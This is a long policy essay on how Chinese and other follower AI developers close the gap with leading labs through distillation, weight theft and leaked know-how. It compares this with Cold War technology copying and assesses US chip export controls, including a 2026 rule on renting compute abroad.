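Public clues can be enough to rebuild a method. Academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to its performance within seven months. They published their system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full architecture and training methods. On a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute, though it guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more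 efficient design.

Developers copied OpenAI's o1 within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOPs and speculates that o1 used ten times as much. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. R1 may not be purely the result of reverse engineering, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's API.

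Epoch AI doubts that know-how alone can make up for a tenfold compute gap. It cites a study of companies in general, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Leading AI companies also gain know-how from others. They read DeepSeek's papers, and although some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, others have moved from universities to the leading companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

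Employers can do little about what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate ways of obtaining a developer's methods, and they judged former employees a feasible source even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These are judgements rather than counts of real leaks, but some leaks have happened. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Developers can split projects so that few people know a whole method, but doing this strictly would slow their own research.

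### Stealing the weights

Weights are easier to guard than know-how, since an overheard phone call can give away an important idea. A developer can keep weights in a few places, and copying them means moving a very large file. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take 26 days to transfer out over a connection limited to ten megabits a second.

An API offers no such protection, because its purpose is to send text out. At Lambert's token counts and four bytes a token, the distillation traffic that Anthropic reported in February came to about 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes. That total includes text the distillers sent, but it is comparable to the size of a large model.

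A 2024 RAND report, described in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Each level should stop a particular class of attacker:

- Level 3 should stop about ten professional hackers with several months and up to $1 million, as well as dishonest employees.
- Level 4 should stop about 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year.
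- Level 5 should stop a state's top-priority operations, with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier AI companies at roughly level 3. If so, a capable state could probably steal a leading model for $10 million or less. That is only a few times what MiniMax's exchanges with Claude would have cost at the prices assumed earlier, and the state would get a complete model.

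Level 5 is further off. According to the FAR.AI talk, developers were not on track to be able to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published the first version of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but claim only that this level of security "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be public, though one may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. The nearest well-known case is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights someone posted online in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it would share them with approved researchers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company launched its limited release. As far as is known, the group could use the model but did not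 get its weights. It could still have collected the model's answers, so a security failure can provide material for distillation even when no weights are stolen.

### A frozen copy and a renewable one

Distillation and weight theft produce different kinds of copy. Stolen weights give the follower everything one version of the model can do, including skills that nobody thought to ask about. A distilled student has only some of the teacher's skills, but the follower can update it whenever the leader releases a better model.

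If a follower steals a leader's newest model on its release day and can run it immediately, its lag starts at zero and grows by a month every month until the next theft. A theft every n months therefore gives an average lag of n/2 months. In the earlier example, a follower that distilled continuously and released a student every four months was seven months behind on average. The thief would match that average by stealing a model every 14 months, although it would be well ahead of the distiller at the start of each period and far behind it at the end.

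A thief can train a stolen model further with RL, or fine-tune it on answers from the leader's newer models, which would combine theft with distillation. It can also use the stolen model as a teacher for on-policy distillation, which closed APIs mostly rule out, and no provider can block its account. However, it has to run the teacher on its own chips, so it doesn't save compute by using the leader's.

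Even with access to stolen weights, a company may prefer distillation. If it sold a stolen model, the owner might recognise it by comparing its outputs with the original's. A distilled student has its own weights, and the dispute over Kimi K3 showed that outsiders find it hard to prove what a model learned from. A government that wants to use a model in secret has less reason to worry about detection, so it has more to gain from theft.

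### Second-hand diffusion

Open release can spread a distilled skill well beyond the company that distilled it. If a follower learns to program from a closed American model and releases its own weights, other developers can distill from the follower's model. If its licence allows this, they break no rules and never deal with the original provider. They also have better access to their teacher than the follower had, because they can see its full reasoning and compute every token's probability. The second distillation may therefore lose less of the skill than the first.

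Thinking Machines took this second step when it trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5, and many developers could do the same. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Most of those developers adapt Qwen instead of using it as a teacher, but their models also inherit whatever Qwen learned from American models.

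Copying a released student takes longer than copying the teacher directly. If one follower releases its student five months after the teacher came out, and another developer then needs two and a half months to redo post-training, the second student is at least seven and a half months behind the teacher. A full new training run would put it ten months behind. So a provider that cuts off one follower but not another delays the one it cut off by perhaps two and a half to five months.

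It is also hard to cut off every follower. Anthropic described distillation by seven Chinese companies. If each had an independent 30% chance of getting past a new defence, the chance that at least one did would be 92% (1 − 0.7^7). Their chances aren't independent, because some share resellers and one defence can stop several companies. But the others benefit only if a company that gets through releases its weights. Alibaba, which collected the most, did not release the weights of its latest flagship.

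Even after an API closes, developers keep the weights they have downloaded and the answers they have saved. Some of those answers were never under the provider's control. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but the trade in other people's conversations remains hard to cut off.

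After a few rounds of copying, it is hard to tell where a skill came from. Some analysts build a kind of family tree of models from the words and phrases that particular models overuse. Based on one such tree, DeepSeek appears to have switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as its source of synthetic data. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and says it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on DeepSeek's output.

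### How far the routes form one system

The routes overlap, and the more they do, the less a follower loses when one closes. Suppose distillation and imported know-how each make a follower's compute three times as effective. If their benefits multiply, the combined factor is nine, and losing distillation sets the follower back 4.9 months at 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. If both mostly supply the same thing, such as a working recipe for reasoning, the combined factor may be little more than three, and losing distillation causes almost no delay.

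These sources of help probably reinforce each other in some cases and substitute for each other in others. DeepSeek's published RL methods help followers build on what they distill. But Moonshot reportedly moved from Claude to OpenAI's models and then to Google's and Meta's, which suggests that one closed teacher can largely replace another. Chips are much harder to replace. Open or stolen weights spare a follower from having to train a particular model, but none of the five routes gives it the compute to train the next one.

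How open each route is also depends on the stage. Followers can gain the skills of a leader's newest closed model only by distilling it, stealing it, using leaked know-how or working out its methods themselves. The leader has some control over most of these routes. Once a follower has released a model with similar skills, nobody controls how those skills spread. The leader's defences can therefore delay that spread but can't reverse it.

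Beijing could also slow that later spread. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, including some not yet released. If they imposed restrictions, Western companies could keep using the versions they already have, but would lose a source of better ones. Chinese developers could still share models with each other.

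## Copying and catch-up in earlier technologies

Economists and historians debated how much a copier gains from a leader's work long before AI. In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrialises late can adopt the newest machines without repeating the trial and error behind them, which others later called the advantage of backwardness. Such a country can grow faster than the leaders did, provided its banks or government can raise the money for large modern factories. Applied to weapons, the idea implies that a rising state can close the gap fairly easily by free riding on the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much less true because modern weapons are too complex to copy cheaply.

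Distillation should let followers catch up quickly if Gerschenkron's idea holds for AI, but if Gilli and Gilli's does, a follower without the leader's industrial base will stay behind no matter what it copies. Several cases of copying during the Cold War are well documented.

### A bomber copied piece by piece

Starting in July 1944, four American B-29 bombers came down in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its time, and the programme had cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it exactly. According to FAS, the Soviet Union then abandoned a bomber that Tupolev had been working on himself.

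Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's engineers copied an American bomber. They took one aircraft apart and measured, photographed and weighed thousands of pieces. They kept a second for reference and flew a third to gather data. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American dimensions, so for each part the engineers had to work out whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They also had to analyse the metals, plastics and synthetic fabrics, and factories had to learn to make them. The remote-controlled guns, which used analog computers to aim, were the hardest system to copy. The engine was easier because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and a suitable Soviet engine already existed.

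The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order and almost three years after the B-29 entered combat. By 1950 the Soviet air force had deployed more than 270, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. According to the magazine, the project modernised the entire Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts supplier. Soviet designers then built their own long-range bombers. The Tu-16 jet began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954, according to Wikipedia's *Tupolev Tu-4*.

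Of the Cold War cases, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber fits Gerschenkron's idea best, but the conditions were unusually good. Stalin assigned hundreds of factories to the project, and Soviet designers already had much of the skill they needed because they had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s. The B-29 was a propeller aircraft and jets were just arriving, so the Soviets had caught up with a generation of bombers that was about to be replaced.

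### Computers and chips

The Soviet Union started close to the frontier in computers too. It had a stored-program computer running in 1951, two years after the first British one. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains that Soviet industry then worked largely apart from the West and fell far behind. In 1964 IBM launched System/360, a family of computers whose larger models could run programs written for the smaller ones. A Soviet family of compatible machines came out at about the same time, but Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

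The Soviet bloc decided to follow IBM's design in a series of computers known as Ryad. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision around 1964, five years before its official date. The first Ryad model went into production in 1972, so copying took about eight years.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that Soviet bloc engineers adopted IBM's instruction set, data formats and many design features. IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, helped them more than studying its hardware. They could not reuse IBM's microcode, the lowest-level software that drives the circuits, because Soviet parts ran at different speeds. They had more success with the operating systems, and one East German Ryad model ran an unmodified IBM one. Still, Western experts judged that the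 Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers found the work dull, and integrating and testing large software systems is hard to learn from documents.

Documents could also mislead Soviet engineers. Western literature had praised circuit boards with many layers, and one large Ryad model used 12. American designers typically used no more than four for a comparable number of parts, because each extra layer led to more defective boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviet engineers didn't know the Americans had become less enthusiastic about extra layers.

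Soviet engineers had similar trouble copying chips. The chips in early Ryad computers had the same circuit diagrams as a popular Texas Instruments series. American factories added gold to precise spots on the silicon to make such chips run faster. Soviet factories apparently couldn't do this well enough, so their engineers added an extra transistor to each circuit instead. The CIA put Soviet manufacturing technique five to seven years behind. According to another CIA report, Western export controls had so far denied the Soviet Union the equipment and methods for mass-producing chips, which it was trying hard to acquire.

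The dates in Goodman's article and the CIA study show how the gap moved:

| Step | West | Soviet bloc | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Transistorised computer (Philco S-2000 and M-220) | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Computer built with integrated circuits, medium or large | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7 to 8 years |
| IBM System/370 and its Ryad counterpart | 1970–71 | about 1980 | 9 to 10 years |

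These gaps are rough because they compare single machines. Most of the gap opened while Soviet designers were working on their own, so copying can't have caused that part, but it didn't close the gap either. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to be using computers in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years. Copying also tied the bloc to IBM's choices, because future machines had to run the software that Soviet bloc users had already adapted.

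Soviet users still gained from Ryad. Goodman notes that for the first time they had a domestic system with disk storage and printers that could handle Cyrillic text. They would probably have been worse off without the copying, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What East Germany gained from spying

Such a measurement exists for East Germany. Western governments restricted exports of advanced goods to the Eastern bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, got around the restrictions with informants inside Western companies, and most of its database of what they delivered survived.

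Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database, which lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 with their dates, sources and keywords. They used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, in West Germany (A_W) and East Germany (A_E). They then estimated

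change in ln(A_W / A_E) over three years = −ρ × (items received in the previous three years / output) + controls

The controls are the difference in patenting between the two countries, the initial productivity gap, and fixed effects for each industry and year. The estimate of ρ is 0.049. The flow of items had a standard deviation of 1.4 per million euros of output across industries and years, so a one-standard-deviation increase narrowed the log gap by 0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069, or about 7%.

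The Stasi may have sent its informants to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked at productive informants who stopped delivering, in many cases probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Using only the drop in information that followed, they estimated ρ at 0.121, more than twice their earlier estimate, though the difference could be due to chance. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted West Germany's lead over 18 other countries, which it shouldn't have affected, and found almost no relationship.

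Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without spying, which means that spying raised it by about 15%. The working paper version had a smaller effect, with East Germany's productivity at the end of the Cold War about 6.5% higher than it would have been without spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the returns from spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

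Even so, the working paper put West German productivity in 1989 at almost three times East Germany's. Electronics received far more stolen information than any other industry, yet West Germany's lead there grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Without spying, the lead would have reached 562%, so copying only slowed the rate at which East Germany fell behind in electronics.

The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Most items were rated average or valuable and had no measurable effect. Spying also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West in productivity. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, ρ was 0.388, compared with 0.032 in the quarter with the largest gap, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to engineers in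 the stronger industries being better able to use what they received.

Spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the simulations, the loss from giving up spying is about a quarter smaller if East German companies respond by patenting more. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded that the Stasi's technical spying failed, partly because it drew resources away from research. Glitz and Meyersson disagree because productivity rose overall and the spying cost little. They leave open whether dependence on spying contributed to the East German economy's poor performance after 1990, when the informants were gone.

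The study gives limited support to Gerschenkron's idea. When an industry's gap was 10% wider than its usual level, it tended to narrow by about 6% over the next three years. But East German industries were returning to their usual distance from West Germany rather than catching up with it. The average log gap was 1.13 in 1972 and 1.06 in 1989.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli attribute such results to the growing complexity of technology. In the early 20th century, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary HMS Dreadnought and challenged British naval superiority. China has struggled to build jet fighters that rival American ones, despite extensive spying. A modern fighter has many more parts that affect one another, and small flaws can ruin the whole aircraft. Gilli and Gilli point out in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat,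 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for an aircraft with one engine.

The know-how that prevents such flaws is spread across many teams and suppliers. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down, so a spy can't get it by stealing the drawings. A copier needs an industrial base nearly as good as the leader's, and building one uses up most of the savings from copying. Gilli and Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that this makes imitation much harder than it used to be.

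In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley took the argument seriously but thought it left out important influences on how military technology spreads, including the arms trade, export controls and intellectual property law. The last two limit followers' access to the parts of the industrial base they need, so policy may cause some of what looks like technical difficulty. The Soviet chip industry fits his point, since it lacked production equipment that the West had refused to sell.

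CNAS (2019) noted that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but warned that China might. NDU Press (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who wrote in 2019, before joining the Biden administration, that American military primacy would be hard to restore because of the reach of China's weapons. If they were right, a follower can take away much of a leader's advantage without copying its best systems. Gilli and Gilli's evidence about fighter aircraft doesn't rule this out.

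### Where distillation resembles these cases

Distillation needs much less conversion than earlier kinds of copying. Tupolev's engineers had to turn an aircraft into drawings, the drawings into tools and materials, and those into another aircraft. The answers a follower collects from a leading model are already in the form it needs, and it can train on them with the same software it uses for its own examples. This is one reason a distillation cycle takes months, while the Tu-4 took two years and Ryad took eight.

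IBM's software is the closest parallel because it was also digital and easy to copy. But it depended on IBM's hardware, so adapting it took years. A model's answers are ordinary text that doesn't depend on the hardware that produced it, so a student model with a different design can learn from them on different chips. Followers that move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's face a problem like the Soviets' with their training software, but distillation neither causes nor solves it.

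Goodman distinguishes a product from the know-how needed to design, build and maintain it, and argues that selling the product usually passes on little of the know-how. Distillation blurs this distinction because a model's answers are products, but its reasoning traces also contain some know-how about solving problems. A follower can't learn from either how the leader trained the model or which experiments failed. If it sees only the leader's successes, it could repeat the Soviet mistake with the 12-layer boards. The risk is smaller for followers with strong research teams, which several Chinese developers have.

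Compute is comparable to the industrial base in the Soviet case. Soviet engineers had the right diagrams for American chips but lacked the factories to make them the same way. A follower may have excellent training text but too few chips to pretrain a large student or serve it to customers. On this evidence, followers would fall further behind if the compute gap widened enough, even with full access to the leader's models. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union couldn't buy the best chip-making equipment, while Chinese developers can still get some of the leaders' chips or rent time on them.

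East German spying helped the industries that were already close to the frontier, which suggests that distillation should do more for a follower with a strong pretrained model than for one that is far behind. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers fit this pattern, since the smallest stayed furthest behind its teacher. The benefit of spying was also concentrated in a few items. This fits the practice of collecting many answers and keeping few, and it is another reason not to judge a distillation campaign by its number of exchanges.

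The informants who stopped delivering are a rough parallel for a provider that blocks a follower's accounts. Glitz and Meyersson could measure the effect because some industries lost their sources while others didn't. Researchers could try the same with AI if a provider's defences protected some skills much better than others. They would need several years of data and a way to tell which answers the follower had lost access to. Only the providers currently have any of this, and they have only part of it.

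East German companies did less of their own research when they received more stolen information, but this displacement is harder to carry over to AI. A follower that distills could likewise put less effort into writing its own examples and building its own training environments, but it could also use the compute it saves for experiments. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, which gives them a stronger reason to keep doing research than a state enterprise in a planned economy had. If the East German figure applied, a follower that lost access to its teacher model would make up about a quarter of the loss through its own work, but I would not put much weight on that number for AI.

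### Where the cases give no guidance

The Soviet Union and East Germany were planned economies under embargo. Goodman says that Soviet travel restrictions kept specialists from learning abroad, and that other political restrictions slowed the spread of imported technology at home. The Soviet system, rather than copying, may therefore explain some of the failure to catch up. Market economies have done better. In the late 18th and early 19th centuries, American agents searched Britain for machines and for skilled workers to run them, and the United States later became the leading industrial power. South Korean electronics companies began by taking foreign products apart and went on to lead the world in memory chips. Copiers can therefore overtake the countries they copy, but the United States and South Korea also acquired people, factories and research of their own, so their success doesn't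 show what copying alone can do.

These cases also provide little evidence about whether a six-month lag, like those in AI, matters in the same way as a longer one, because none of the earlier technologies changed as much in half a year as AI does. The Soviet bloc, for example, was seven years behind in computers, a full generation.

Finally, unlike a copied bomber, a student model that has learned to program can help develop its successor by writing training code, generating data and running experiments. If that help becomes large, a follower could gain more from each round of copying than the Soviet Union or East Germany did. The leader would get the same kind of help from a stronger model and have more compute, so the gap could also grow faster than in any of these cases.

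## Whether distillation undercuts chip controls

American controls on AI chips are based on the expectation that a follower without enough hardware will stay behind no matter what else it learns, as the Soviet chip industry stayed behind. Distillation complicates this because a follower can buy some of the outputs of models running on that hardware and use them to train its own.

### Buying the output instead of the chips

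The 2022 export rules restricted chip exports but not access to the answers that American companies' models produce. The think tank IAPS cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on R&D compute since 2024. A competitor that trains on their models' answers gets part of the benefit of that spending for perhaps a few million dollars. IAPS therefore describes distillation as a partial way around the controls.

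The leader's chips also run computation that the follower would otherwise run itself. They generate the training data, and when Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, they processed those requests too.

Nathan Lambert's point that API access is easier to get than smuggled chips also holds up well. A company that wants to smuggle 10,000 chips needs a buyer with a plausible story, a shipping route, a building with enough power, and engineers to connect the machines. Distillation requires accounts and a way to pay, and the company can replace an account that the provider closes. About 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 belonged to a single proxy network, according to IAPS.

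### Where the follower still needs chips

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same campaigns. IAPS reports that the company argued that distillation at scale takes substantial compute, so chip controls also limit how much a follower can distill. Collecting answers takes almost no compute, but the follower needs much more to pretrain a student large enough to learn from them, run experiments to find out which answers help, and generate its own attempts for RL. In a later memo, IAPS gives DeepSeek's V4 as an example. DeepSeek reportedly trained it in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale there, and probably used distillation as well. If both reports are right, DeepSeek made an effort to get both restricted chips and another model's answers.

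Serving customers also takes chips, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, from mid-2025, reported that the restrictions hurt most there. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was very slow a few days after its launch, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Both companies released their weights, so foreign hosts with better hardware could run the models for users. That gets around the shortage, but the hosts collect the revenue. Distillation helps a little because a small distilled model needs fewer chips for each reply than a large model of similar skill.

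The evidence from Mint is more than a year old and predates the flagship models that now need the most hardware, but it still shows that a company can catch up on benchmarks and remain unable to sell its model widely.

### Substitutes or complements

Under the lag formula, halving the follower's compute adds 12 ln(2) / ln(g) months to its lag, however much compute distillation saves. That is 3.1 months if the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15). With a tenfold compute gap, distillation that saves a factor of three cuts the lag from 10.2 to 5.3 months, and halving the follower's chips then raises it to 8.4. Distillation therefore shrinks the lag that controls produce, but each further halving of the follower's chips adds as many months as it would without distillation. A critic who says that distillation has halved the lead and an official who says that tighter controls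 would still add three months can both be right.

This assumes that teacher data multiplies the follower's compute by a fixed factor. Teacher data might instead replace a fixed amount of compute, which would make it a substitute for chips. Or the factor might shrink when the follower has fewer chips, which would make teacher data and chips complements. The table compares these cases at g = 15 with a tenfold gap. Before the cut, distillation in the last three rows is equivalent to tripling the follower's compute.

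| What teacher data does | Lag now (months) | Lag with half the chips | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Triples effective compute | 5.3 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Replaces a fixed amount of compute, worth twice the follower's current chips | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Triples effective compute, but only doubles it after the cut | 5.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Chip controls lose most of their effect only in the third row. The main support for that row is the argument that a teacher model mostly provides the starting point for RL, which saves a fixed amount of compute. But people who hold this view also think the saving is small. If the saving is worth half the follower's current chips, the lag is 8.4 months, and halving the chips adds 1.8 months. In that case, the controls would lose some of their effect, but distillation would not shorten the lag much either.

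Other evidence is mixed. The smallest students that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers gained least on hard tests, so a follower that can't train a large student probably gets less from the same answers, as in the fourth row. The Apple experiments by Busbridge and colleagues support the substitute view, since distillation lost its advantage over ordinary pretraining once the student had enough compute. A fixed factor is a reasonable guess for moderate cuts in chips, but a poor one for cuts so deep that the follower can no longer pretrain a competitive student.

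The distinction also affects how chip controls combine with defences against distillation. If the follower loses both its teacher and half its chips, the lag rises to 13.3 months in every row, about eight months more than now. When teacher data is a fixed multiplier, this increase is exactly the sum of the separate effects, 4.9 months from losing the teacher and 3.1 from losing the chips. When teacher data replaces chips, the separate effects total only 5.7 months, because the follower can rely more on whichever input it still has. IAPS calls action against distillation part of a "defense-in-depth strategy" that gets the most out of export controls, and its argument is strongest when teacher data replaces chips. When teacher data and chips are complements, either measure alone adds 4.9 months and the other then adds only about three.

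The formula can also fail when the follower is so close behind that time limits it more than compute does. A follower with a saving factor of five has a compute lag of 3.1 months, but if it needs five months to collect answers, train and release a model, its real lag is five months. Halving its chips raises the compute lag to 6.1 months, so the real lag grows by only about one month. However, training also takes longer with fewer chips. If the follower does the same three-month run on half as many chips, the run takes six months and the whole cycle takes eight instead of five.

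### The November rule on rented chips

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent the chips it couldn't import. WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The bureau reversed that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November.

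Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, so a customer can't avoid the threshold just by splitting one training run between sites.

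The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Europe starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau decides case by case. Access through an intermediary counts too. If a data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the exporter has to resolve that red flag before shipping. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

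The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is American. The bureau considers chips more likely to reach barred users through these countries than through most others.

The threshold is low for pretraining but high for fine-tuning. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Chips in training often reach perhaps a third of their top speed, which leaves 2.5 × 10^17. At that speed, training Kimi K2.5 would take about nine months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and flagship models have grown since then. Fine-tuning a model of R1's size on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's SFT set, would take about five hours (at six operations for each active weight and token). A Chinese company that already had a pretrained model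 could therefore rent chips below the threshold and still train on everything it had collected from an American model.

This agrees with Kyle Chan's view that distillation defences mainly slow interim releases and compute limits mainly slow flagships. RL fits his division less well. It is part of post-training, but it needs many of the follower's own chips, so compute limits should also slow some interim releases.

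How much the rule achieves depends partly on courts and licensing officials. WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives the bureau all the authority it claims. The bureau had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have supplied that authority, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split. Washington has also eased direct exports, and in January officials began to consider licences for selling H200 chips to approved buyers in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). If they grant many, Chinese companies could buy the same class of chip that the November rule makes harder to rent.

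### What Moonshot stands to lose

Moonshot rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers, so the rule should affect it more than most. The company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not come out until about the middle of 2027, according to a Russian account of the same report, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). That date fits a 12-month gap, since Kimi K3 came out in July 2026.

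Reuters' source also said that the compute available inside China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The Information had reported that the company dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The rule applies worldwide, so to rent in Europe Moonshot would need a licensed operator or a contract below the threshold.

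Doubling the release interval from six to 12 months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag between flagships, about the same as halving its chips in the formula. That is expected if each flagship takes a fixed amount of computing. But the estimate comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule doesn't impose.

Longer gaps between flagship models would also make distillation more useful to Moonshot. A company that can't afford a new pretraining run can still improve its existing model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers. This may help explain why Moonshot reportedly started distilling from Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences.

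Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic hardware could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the November rule will have delayed Chinese developers but weakened later controls.

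### Measures against extraction

American officials have also tried to stop distillation itself. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called adversarial distillation. The memorandum committed the government to telling AI companies what it knows about the distillers, developing good defensive practices and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The office also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses, including for open models.

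IAPS criticised the memorandum for leaving out chip exports, remote access to chips and any specific penalty. The November rule has since dealt with remote access, but on general national security grounds, without tying it to distillation. The most visible step on accountability has been the joint advisory in September, in which three agencies named six Chinese companies but imposed no penalty.

Congress has considered going further. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would assess which foreign companies extract models or run networks of fraudulent accounts. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive controlled American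 goods. The President could also impose sanctions that freeze their assets. IAPS supported the bill but noted that competition law might still deter American AI companies from sharing evidence with one another. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both houses by the end of this Congress in early January 2027.

IAPS also suggested using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the President to impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a serious enough threat to the country. The government first used it in February 2026. IAPS concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new reading of the law. Hidden reasoning traces might qualify more easily than ordinary answers, which providers sell to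 anyone.

China's commerce ministry has rejected the American allegations as groundless and threatened countermeasures, so Washington can't count on Chinese authorities to help with enforcement.

Limits on distillation are harder to enforce than limits on chip exports. Few companies make advanced chips, the chips have to be physically shipped, and officials can refuse a licence before a sale. With distillation, the model provider sees only customers asking programming questions, often through a reseller, and by the time it identifies them they have saved the answers. IAPS argues that the companies Anthropic and OpenAI named presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, but carried on because the expected consequences were trivial compared with what they gained.

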